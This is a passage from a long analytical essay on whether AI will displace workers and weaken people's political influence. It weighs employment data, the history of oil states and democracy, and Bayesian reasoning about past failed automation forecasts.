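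Each of these puzzles also has a definite solution, whereas people doing new work often have to decide what is worth doing. In November, METR tested something closer to this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

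AI models are weaker at work with vague goals, probably because of how developers train them. They reward a model for succeeding, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If this weakness lasts, people will have an advantage in new work while its goals are still vague, but they may lose that advantage once someone defines success clearly enough to train a model to do the work.

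### Employment since ChatGPT

There was no sign of mass unemployment by the middle of 2026. In May The Economist reported that the share of working-age people with a job was at a record high across the OECD's mostly rich countries, and that America employed more people than ever in industries exposed to AI, such as law. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy. As of May, seven showed no evidence of it.

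The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4-generated ratings of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

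| Group | Jobs in June 2026 (November 2022 = 100) |
|---|---|
| All workers | 106 |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | 104 |
| Aged 35 to 40 | 111 |
| Aged 22 to 25 | 98 |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | 110 |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | 89 |

The study's best-known result is that employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. This figure comes from the last two rows, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Employment of young people in exposed jobs actually fell by 11 percent. The gap between the two groups, measured the same way, was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13 percent as their main figure for that month, but they adjusted for shocks to particular firms, so that figure isn't comparable with the 19 percent.

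Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has not diverged the way employment has. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. They found that employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mostly use it to help with their work. They suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge of new graduates more easily than what people learn on the job.

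Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it persists when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Remote work could also explain the gap, since many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, and a firm might avoid hiring beginners it would have to train remotely. But the gap also persists after controlling for remote work.

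Education is harder to rule out. The gap shrinks when the economists control for how much schooling each occupation requires. Perhaps something other than AI has hurt graduates, or AI hurts them because it can supply the kind of knowledge they learned in college. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and The Economist notes that American graduates were already struggling by then. But exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall is not just a return to normal.

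National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out new firms because it follows a fixed set. Still, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains part of it, because neither interest rates nor remote work would be expected to cause losses mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Nobody has established how much of the gap AI explains.

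The gap is also compatible with healthy total employment. Early-career workers held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022. Even if the full 19 percent shortfall had applied to all of them, it would have equaled about 1.4 percent of employment.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Employment may have held up because new technology spreads slowly and so destroys jobs slowly. The Economist infers this from Gordon's limit of about 2.5 percent a year on growth in the leading economy. Countries that grew faster were only catching up with a richer one that had already made the technological progress.

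This inference has a gap, because machines can displace workers without raising income per person. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of output and new machines take over the work of ten. If those ten find equally productive work, output rises to 110 and income per person grows by 10 percent, four times Gordon's maximum. If they find no work, output and income per person stay the same. Gordon's finding therefore suggests a limit on how fast displaced workers have moved into productive new jobs, but not on how fast workers can lose their old ones.

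The tractor is better evidence, because it shows how long one useful machine took to replace the workers and animals it competed with. But every farm had to buy its own tractor, and a farmer who bought an early model was stuck with its faults. AI runs largely on computers that firms already own, and its users can switch to a better model when one comes out. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI. It is also getting cheaper. OpenAI charges 20 percent less for the same amount of text with GPT-6.2 Astra than it did with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

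Employers have strong reasons to use AI. Tawil points out that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, and that companies built around AI could take business from those that adopt it slowly. AI may also speed up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that AI was improving about twice as fast at Anthropic as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

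However, workers can use chatbots without being replaced by them. To replace workers, a firm usually has to reorganize around AI, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change. Hospitals, courts and banks will want people to check important results, and licensing rules protect some professions.

OpenAI has fewer of these obstacles than almost any other employer. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, yet the company says people are still central to its research. The main obstacle to automation there seems to be what AI can't do, not reluctance to adopt it. If that obstacle disappeared, firms like OpenAI could automate much faster than farmers replaced their horses. Robots would probably spread more slowly than software, since someone has to build each one.

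Briggs and Dong expect AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole period of adoption, or about 10 million in the United States, but to add only about 1 million people to the unemployed at the peak. They based their estimate of job losses on how past productivity gains affected employment. Their unemployment estimate depends on displaced workers finding other work, and they expect AI to create new occupations as earlier technology did. Anyone who thinks AI could also do those new jobs has little reason to accept that estimate.

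### What each view would have predicted

Since 2022, total employment has kept growing, industries exposed to AI have kept hiring, and workers who use AI as a tool have done well, as someone who held the false-alarm view would have expected. Someone who held the generality view would have expected the same models to improve at many unrelated kinds of work at once, and junior office workers to suffer first. Both seem to be happening, though the evidence on jobs is less certain.

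Each side's best evidence does little to settle the argument, because the other side can explain it. Defenders of the generality argument expect mass job losses only after AI becomes general, and AI that fails five-sixths of freelance projects is not general. Skeptics can accept the job losses among young workers, because earlier machines also hurt particular groups without reducing total employment.

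OpenAI's result on unfamiliar problems is harder for the skeptics to explain, because a model that can work out new rules by itself might also do the new tasks that would otherwise go to displaced workers. But METR's models designed useless evaluations, and Naam found that AI's performance at work is falling further behind what benchmarks predict. These two findings are harder to reconcile with the generality view, and they suggest that people may keep an advantage in poorly defined work for longer than rising test scores imply.

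Amodei has forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. For that to happen, employment in those jobs would have to fall much faster than it has so far. In the ADP sample, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 11 percent in a little over three and a half years. At that rate, it would fall by about another 15 percent over the next five years. Amodei expects AI to keep improving quickly, so he would not expect the rate to stay the same.

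## Whether losing power is the same forecast as losing wages

The main forecasts concern different losses, so different evidence counts against each. Amodei's forecast is about jobs, so we will eventually be able to check it against payroll records. Kulveit and colleagues think people may lose influence while growing richer, so payroll records can't test their forecast of gradual disempowerment. Marx allowed for something similar when he argued that workers could fall behind even as their pay rose.

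| Forecast | What people lose | What could still rise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute immiseration | Their living standard | Output and profits | Real wages that rise for decades |
| Relative immiseration | Their share of output | Real wages | A labor share that holds steady |
| Technological unemployment | Their jobs | Output | Employment that holds up as machines spread |
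| Relative disempowerment | Their share of influence over the economy, culture and the state | Incomes, including investment income and public payments | Governments and markets that still respond to people after AI has taken over most work |
| Absolute disempowerment | Influence, and the means to meet basic needs | Output | People who can still afford food, land and energy at that point |

### Richer, with less say

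American households do about 70 percent of the spending in their economy, which is one reason firms make what people want. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending doubles from 70 to 140. If prices and population stay the same, people can buy twice as much. But their share of spending has dropped to 14 percent, and most firms now serve other buyers, such as companies building data centers for AI.

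Relative immiseration and relative disempowerment would look much the same in the national accounts, and rising wages would refute neither forecast. They are still different forecasts. In Marx's, capitalists gain what workers lose and still need workers to produce it. Marx and Engels therefore expected workers to grow stronger, and in the *Manifesto* factories bring them together in ever larger numbers until they can organize and overthrow the owners. In relative disempowerment, AI does people's work, so they have less to bargain with. Owners can lose influence too, if they hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

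Disempowerment is also harder to measure. Economists have a definition of labor's share and two centuries of British estimates, but no agreed measure of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labor's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, not how much control they had lost. A saver who lets a fund manager pick her stocks keeps her influence as long as he serves her interests and she can dismiss him.

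More useful tests would be whether policy still changes when voters change their minds, and whether companies still drop a product when people stop buying it. These tests will matter most once AI does a large part of the work. Until then, the best evidence comes from times and places where governments' and employers' need for people rose or fell.

### Votes, unions and welfare in the industrial age

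As machinery spread, ordinary people gained influence. After the Reform Act of 1832, roughly one man in five and no women could vote in England and Wales. By 1928 nearly all British adults could. Over the same century, workers won the right to form unions, and governments began to pay for pensions and sick leave. The *Manifesto* had described the state as a committee for running the common affairs of the capitalist class, so anyone who makes the false-alarm argument can say the pessimists were also wrong about politics.

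Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments and employers made these concessions because they needed people. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who needed soldiers and taxes had to bargain with their subjects. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

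In the 19th century, machines spread while the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers grew, so the overall trend fits both explanations. Conscription allows a better test because countries introduced it at different times.

The British reform of 1918 supports the link. Two years after introducing conscription, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, and it barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. But Parliament had also extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when the army consisted of volunteers. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, yet from 1849 to 1918 it weighted their votes for its own parliament by how much tax they paid.

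So conscription was neither necessary nor sufficient for an equal vote. The evidence that it affected taxes is better. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top income tax rates far more than others did. The top American rate went from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

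Fear of revolt may explain more about why the vote spread. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that the poor mostly got it by fighting for it, whereas parties later gave women the vote in the hope of winning their support. People can threaten a revolt even if nobody needs their labor, but the threat is much more serious when the government depends on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on them.

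Governments already need people less as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made mass armies possible in the 19th century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late 20th. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later but kept the lower voting age. Britain also kept its wide franchise after conscription ended. People evidently don't lose political influence as soon as one of its original causes disappears, though both governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

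The decline of unions gives the pessimists more support. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. Employers needed workers throughout that decline, so workers can lose influence without general AI.

Being needed for their work gives people power only if they can withhold that work. The economy of the American South before the Civil War depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. Kulveit and colleagues may still be right that people would lose influence if nobody needed them.

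Welfare programs are weaker evidence of workers' influence than votes are, because a government can use benefits to reduce people's say in politics. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced sickness insurance in 1883 while his government was suppressing socialist meetings and newspapers, hoping to win workers away from the socialists. Some oil-rich governments have used payments this way on a much larger scale.

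### What oil does to democracy

Governments funded by oil need little tax from their citizens, and oil wells employ few people. If influence comes from being needed, these citizens should have less of it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 (fully authoritarian) to 10 (fully democratic) and compared the score with fuel exports as a share of the country's output five years earlier. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of the population, and OECD membership.

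Each additional percentage point of fuel exports as a share of output was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. In Kuwait and Nigeria, fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of output, which implies a loss of roughly 1.5 points. Oil did more harm in poor countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the score by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil. Food exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

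These results come largely from comparing countries with one another, which can mislead. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before prospectors found large amounts of oil there in 1938, so oil can't be the whole reason it is not a democracy. One solution is to compare each country only with its own past. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a significant effect, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

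Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on such comparisons. They used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil wealth made countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments in developing countries took control of it in the 1970s. If so, the harm depended on who received the money, as the theory of rentier states would predict.

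Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but Lall reached the same conclusion after using statistical estimates to fill gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of existing studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though its size varied considerably across regions and political institutions.

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that had none. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Some other researchers find no lasting effect. On balance, oil revenue has probably held back democracy since the 1970s, mostly in countries where democracy was already weak or absent.

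Ross also tested possible explanations. Countries that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and firms were more democratic a year later, but this effect faded within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, though he found only weak evidence that the spending made them less democratic. He called these tests suggestive rather than conclusive.

Oil is an imperfect analogy for AI. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which is encouraging for other established democracies. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to staff its hospitals and army. General AI could remove the need for both their taxes and their labor, so it might weaken democracies that oil did not. However, AI profits would reach private companies first, and a government might need its voters' support to tax those profits.

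### Are the citizens of oil states poor?

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for "token taxes", surcharges that people would pay when they use an AI model, and cite oil states as a warning. They write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". They blame this partly on governments having no incentive to look after their people, and expect AI revenue to have the same effect.

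The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classifies as high-income countries. Some of their citizens are poor, but most are not close to abject poverty. Ross also described the Arab oil states as high-income, and suggested that resource-rich governments can generously subsidize health care and education while their people have little political voice.

The claim is closer to the truth about Venezuela. A survey by Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas found that about three-quarters of Venezuelans lived in extreme poverty in 2021, though later surveys found fewer. But Venezuela is a poor example of oil money making a government indifferent. It was a democracy living on oil exports for four decades from 1958, and mass poverty came after its oil revenue collapsed.

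The Gulf states illustrate relative disempowerment more than poverty. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending, including money for housing and higher pay for public employees. The government did not offer elections for a national parliament. Saudi citizens could therefore gain a good deal of money without gaining much control over the state.

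This weakens Irwin and colleagues' prediction that governments will stop providing for citizens whose taxes they don't need, since rulers may provide for people they fear, feel obliged to or want loyalty from. It does less to weaken the forecast of relative disempowerment, under which public payments could still be generous.

Foreign workers complicate the comparison further. They make up about two-fifths of the population of Saudi Arabia and of Oman and do much of the work, but they have almost no political rights. Many can lose their residence permit along with their job, so striking is risky. These economies depend on human labor, but mostly from people who can't use that dependence to gain political power.

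### Would people fight back?

Saudi Arabia's spending in 2011 suggests that even a government with plenty of oil worries about unrest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of pressure. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. For example, companies that profit from AI lobby for weaker rules and then profit more. He also expects feedback in the other direction, because people who lose jobs or autonomy will organize against the technology.

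Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also cites Marx, whose account of capitalism became a program for mass movements that then changed the society Marx had described, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize than the Luddites were, because many are highly skilled.

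He imagines two hostile camps, people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has pushed aside. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has stronger labor protections than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over companies, so the same technology could have different political effects in each.

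His charge that the paper includes only harmful feedback is overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and consider whether voters could use the state to restrain companies. They argue that these checks would weaken. A strike does little harm to an employer if AI can do the strikers' work. Automated surveillance could let a state detect a protest movement early, and a state that no longer needed people's cooperation to function day to day could more easily ignore them.

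Jedlička mentions this reply but treats it as an assumption. He is right that nobody has shown that AI could reliably prevent unrest, and revolutions regularly surprise the governments they overthrow. But he also concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. His examples therefore give good reason to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed.

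The Iranian revolution fits both arguments. Ross notes that the shah's government had spent much of its oil wealth on the military. Mass protests still brought it down in 1979, as Jedlička might have expected. But striking oil workers had cut off much of the government's revenue, and the army's commanders finally declared that they would stay neutral. If machines had run the oil fields and the army, neither the strikes nor the army's neutrality could have happened in the same way.

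Workers therefore have more bargaining power if they organize while AI can do only part of their work. After striking for nearly five months, the Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Workers who wait until AI can do nearly all of their work would have to rely on laws they had already won, on their votes, or on the risk of disorder.

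Rising incomes could make people wait too long to act. Kulveit and colleagues think that public services might improve and crime might fall while people lose power, so most people may not at any point feel a loss worth striking over. The junior office workers who seem most exposed today may be an exception, because they could lose jobs well before AI becomes general. But they are a small part of the workforce, and those who were never hired can't strike.

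## How much weight a record of failed forecasts can bear

Workers who wait too long to organize against AI disempowerment may find that their strikes no longer hurt anyone, but organizing is wasted effort if the threat never arrives. Whether they should organize now therefore depends partly on how likely the threat is. People who think it unlikely mostly point to past forecasters who were wrong. They judge the threat by its reference class, that is, by how often similar warnings came true.

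According to *False alarms and close calls*, 76 percent of the tornado warnings the US National Weather Service issued in 2003 were false alarms. That figure deserves trust because one agency gave many warnings of the same kind and soon learned whether each was right. The next warning is still worth heeding, because about one in four was correct and going down to the cellar takes little effort.

### One case, many classes

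Automation forecasts are much harder to count, partly because it is unclear which forecasts to group together. An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die next year could use the death rate for men of 50, for smokers or for marathon runners, and each rate is different. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for theories that define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main theories of probability face a version of it as well. The members of a narrower class are more like the man, but there are fewer of them to count.

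AI has at least four candidate classes:

| Class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of lasting mass unemployment | None has yet come true for a whole modern economy | Most people will keep working |
| Machines that took over one trade's main task | Hand spinners and telephone operators lost nearly all their work, while bank tellers became more numerous before they declined | Some trades will suffer badly, sometimes after a delay |
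| Animals whose labor engines replaced | The number of American horses fell by about 85 percent | Most people will lose their work |
| Citizens whose government could live on oil | Many kept good incomes but had little political voice | People may be comfortable and powerless |

Skeptics compare AI to the machines in past failed warnings, all of which left most work to people. Pessimists compare it to the engines that displaced horses by doing nearly all of their work. In both cases, the outcome depended largely on how much the machines could do. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing how general AI will become, which is much of what they were supposed to help us work out. Using single trades as the comparison avoids this circularity, but it doesn't show what happens when every trade is exposed at once.

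### Coffee, tobacco and other analogies

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that forecasters had grown careless about such comparisons. "Outside view" originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at statistics for a group of similar cases, called a reference class. He wrote that people now also used the term for trend lines, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He had no objection to real reference classes, but thought that their good reputation was making guesswork seem more credible. A real reference class needs a decent number of closely similar cases, and any looser comparison is an analogy.

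By that standard, the horse, the 1964 committee and its successors are all analogies. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone torn between treating AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. The choice matters because new technologies have mostly left people in work, and there is no comparable record for new intelligent species.

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized a cruder argument, that AI would be fine because people had once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. Alexander replied that one false alarm proves only that false alarms exist, which everyone knew, and that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline. For the argument to work, the skeptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done so or could. He admitted that his own side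 makes the same mistake. For example, the AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to release it, but that is very weak evidence about whether superhuman AI is possible.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur followed up 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology. Another researcher had compiled the cases by 1977, before the science on many of them was settled, so nobody could have picked them for how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, so a warning about health deserved roughly even odds. His result can't be transferred to warnings about jobs, but it rules out the idea that alarms about technology are nearly always false.

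Automation skeptics can point out that several of the failed forecasters made the same mistake. They saw machines taking over existing tasks, inferred that people would run out of work, and underestimated the new demand that cheaper production creates. It makes sense to check a new forecast for that mistake before accepting its conclusion. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer adds that people are always tempted to believe they live in a privileged time. One reader who disagreed with Kokotajlo reported that remembering to take the outside view often led to more accurate beliefs.

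The record of failed forecasts is a good reason to demand that anyone predicting mass unemployment explain why new jobs will not make up for those lost. It doesn't show that every such explanation is wrong. People who expect general AI do offer one, and it may avoid the mistake in the earlier forecasts.

### Two hypotheses that predicted the same past

Suppose someone in 1960 thought three hypotheses equally likely: that the narrow machines then coming into use would cause lasting mass unemployment, that only general machines would, and that no machine ever would. Suppose also that employment had only a 10 percent chance of holding up as well as it has if the first hypothesis was true, and was certain to if either of the others was. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the actual outcome under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add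 up to 100 percent. These numbers are illustrative, as are the other starting guesses below.

| Hypothesis | Probability in 1960 | Chance of the employment record | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow machines are enough | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Only general machines are enough | 33% | 100% | 48% |
| No machine is enough | 33% | 100% | 48% |

The record of failed forecasts nearly rules out the hypothesis that narrow machines are enough to end work. But it doesn't favor the skeptic's hypothesis that no machine ever will over the hypothesis that a more general machine would, because both predict that employment would survive narrow machines.

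The record is still slightly relevant to general AI. If narrow machines were enough to put people out of work, general ones would be too, so in 1960 this person gave a 67 percent chance that general machines would displace people. That estimate has since fallen to 52 percent. The whole drop comes from having taken the alarm about narrow machines seriously, so someone who always thought that only general machines were dangerous has no reason to lower their estimate.

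### How often people wrongly call a machine general

The failed forecasts tell us more about the forecasters' judgment of machines. People today claim that AI will become general within ten years or so, and others made comparable claims before. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the next result from a short run of earlier ones. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance of success next time is

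(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If four people have called a technology general and all four were wrong, the next such claim has a one in six (17 percent) chance of being right, before anyone examines the technology.

Of the four forecasts that might be counted as failures, those of the 1964 committee, Herbert Simon in 1965 and Rifkin in 1995 belong on the list, but Leontief's from 1983 does not. Simon's is the clearest case, because he said that by 1985 machines would do any work a man can do. The committee believed that machines already had the skills of a high school graduate. Rifkin never said that computers could do everything, but he said that they left displaced workers no sector to move to, which is nearly the same claim. Leontief gave no date, and computers have continued to take over mental work, so his claim is still open.

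With three false claims on record, the next one has a one in five chance of being true. A strict reader who also removes Rifkin is left with two false claims, which raises the chance to one in four. Correcting the count therefore helps those who expect general AI. A wider search would help the skeptics, because early AI researchers besides Simon also promised human-level machines within a generation. Ten false claims would lower the chance to one in twelve.

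Laplace's rule has a more basic flaw, which Tom Davidson sets out in *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*. Before the first trial, it always gives a chance of one half. It would have put the risk of nuclear war in 1950 at 50 percent, and also the risk that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. Davidson suggests choosing a sensible chance for the first trial instead, from reference classes if possible. If that chance is 1/M, the chance after N failures is

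1 / (N + M).

With M = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Someone who would have given the first claim of generality one chance in ten should give the fourth one chance in thirteen, or about 8 percent, if the first three have failed. The starting guess therefore affects the estimate far more than the three failures do.

Davidson used the same approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. He estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence, which need not do physical work, from little more than nobody having built it yet. His central figure was 8 percent by 2036. In a discussion of the report, he said this would fall to about 4 percent if nobody had built it by the end of 2028, whereas Laplace's rule would give 10 percent. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there was never a clear first trial.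 The method is meant to produce only a starting point, so that criticism is too harsh, but it is a good reason not to treat 8 percent as a measurement.

### Adding direct evidence

Another objection, from a reader of Davidson's post, is that technology improves, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. A claim about AI in 2026 therefore doesn't have the same odds of being right as Simon's did, and judging it requires looking at what the machines can do.

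One chance in six is the same as odds of 1 to 5. Suppose that AI's present abilities would be five times as likely if the claim of generality were right as they would be if it were wrong. The odds then become 5 to 5, which is a probability of 50 percent.

Whether a multiplier of five is reasonable depends on how often false claims came with impressive machines. This happened often enough that an impressive machine is weak evidence. Life's photograph of the Milwaukee-Matic impressed people in 1963, but that machine only cut metal. Today's AI can write software, draft a contract and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which no machine of the 1960s or 1990s could do. That breadth might justify a large multiplier. AI's trouble with most freelance projects and with vague goals is evidence against the claim. If those failures are twice as likely when the claim is wrong, the multiplier drops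 from 5 to 2.5.

| Basis for the starting figure | Record alone | Multiplier of 2.5 | Multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false claims, Laplace's rule | 25% | 45% | 63% |
| Four false claims, Laplace's rule | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Three false claims, first chance of one in ten | 8% | 17% | 29% |

Two reasonable people could read the same history and test results and reach estimates of 17 and 63 percent. They would learn more by arguing about the multiplier than by collecting more old forecasts, because tests can still change the multiplier.

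### From general AI to lost power

General AI would not by itself mean that people lose power. It would have to displace most workers, and those workers would then have to lose most of their influence. The chance of all three is the chance of general AI, times the chance of displacement given general AI, times the chance of lost influence given both. These are three invented readers:

| Reader | General AI in ten years or so | Most workers displaced, if so | Most influence lost, if so | All three |
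|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 17% | 50% | 40% | 3% |
| Undecided | 33% | 70% | 50% | 12% |
| Worried | 60% | 80% | 70% | 34% |

Old claims of generality are evidence mainly about the first of these probabilities, the chance of general AI. The chance of displacement depends more on how cheap and plentiful the machines are, and evidence such as the history of oil states is more relevant to the chance of lost influence. If a skeptic persuaded the worried reader to halve the chance of general AI, the result would fall from 34 percent to 17, which is still far from negligible. A convincing argument that people would keep their influence through votes and law could lower it just as much, and that argument wouldn't depend on failed forecasts.

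The product covers only one way people could lose power. They might also lose influence while they still have jobs, as American workers did when unions declined, or general AI might arrive after the ten years. So the overall chance that people lose power is higher than the last column shows.

### Distortions in the record

The forecasts are less independent than one would expect from their dates, so their three failures are weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be. The committee and Simon wrote about the same generation of computers, within roughly a year of each other. Heilbroner, who had signed the committee's memorandum, and Leontief both recommended Rifkin's book.

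Most lists of failed forecasts also come from people who were looking for failures. Alexander gives the example of someone who sets out to find Russia's advantages over Ukraine and reports that it has good tanks. This shows only that Russia leads in at least one respect out of a hundred. The same fact would mean more if it had turned up in a random check. The R Street Institute's collection of bad predictions is a similarly one-sided search. It leaves out typists and telephone operators, whose decline Rifkin foresaw, and optimists' mistakes, such as the 1966 commission's assumption that governments would never again let demand grow slowly.

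Even a fair list of forecasts can wrongly count some as failures. Alexander notes that kings had feared coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that coffeehouse meetings did contribute to revolutions in England and France. Hansen and Tickner re-examined 88 supposed false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, and found only four clear cases of regulators acting against a danger that didn't exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or the science was still unsettled. The unsettled cases can't be counted as true alarms either, so the count mainly shows that critics dismissed the alarms too early.

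A warning can also fail because people acted on it. PreventionWeb reports that five case studies in the same agency's report illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings. Admirers of Marx can make a similar claim for him, since fear of socialism helped bring about Bismarck's sickness insurance and other reforms. This may excuse part of his forecast, but British wages had already been rising for decades before any Marxist party had influence there. Prevention does very little to excuse the American forecasts. The American tax cut of 1964 came shortly before the Triple Revolution memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused it, although the wider worry about joblessness may have helped. The United States never adopted the 30-hour week that Rifkin wanted, and employment grew anyway.

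### Deadlines that keep moving

In a second post, Astral Codex Ten (2024) defended people who keep repeating a warning. In its example, a doctor tells a patient that 100 milligrams of a new drug might be unsafe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same about 250 and then 500 milligrams, and the patient stops listening and dies at 1,000. Alexander argues that a warning about what might happen now isn't refuted when it doesn't happen. A commenter asked how many safe doses it should take before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless.

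Both have a point, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, and a 50 percent chance that it has a lethal dose somewhere below 2,000 milligrams, with every amount in that range equally likely.

| Highest safe dose so far | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next 500 mg kills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
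| 500 mg | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 67% | 17% |
| 1,500 mg | 80% | 20% |

Each safe dose should make the doctor more confident that the drug is harmless, but also more worried about the next increase. The doctor had said that the lethal dose could be no higher than 2,000 milligrams, so the worry has to stop once that dose proves safe. A doctor who set no limit could keep worrying after any number of safe doses.

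For AI, the dose corresponds to how much machines can do. Alexander's defense covers people who said a new machine might end work, but not Simon, who predicted what machines would do by 1985, or the committee, which thought permanent joblessness had begun.

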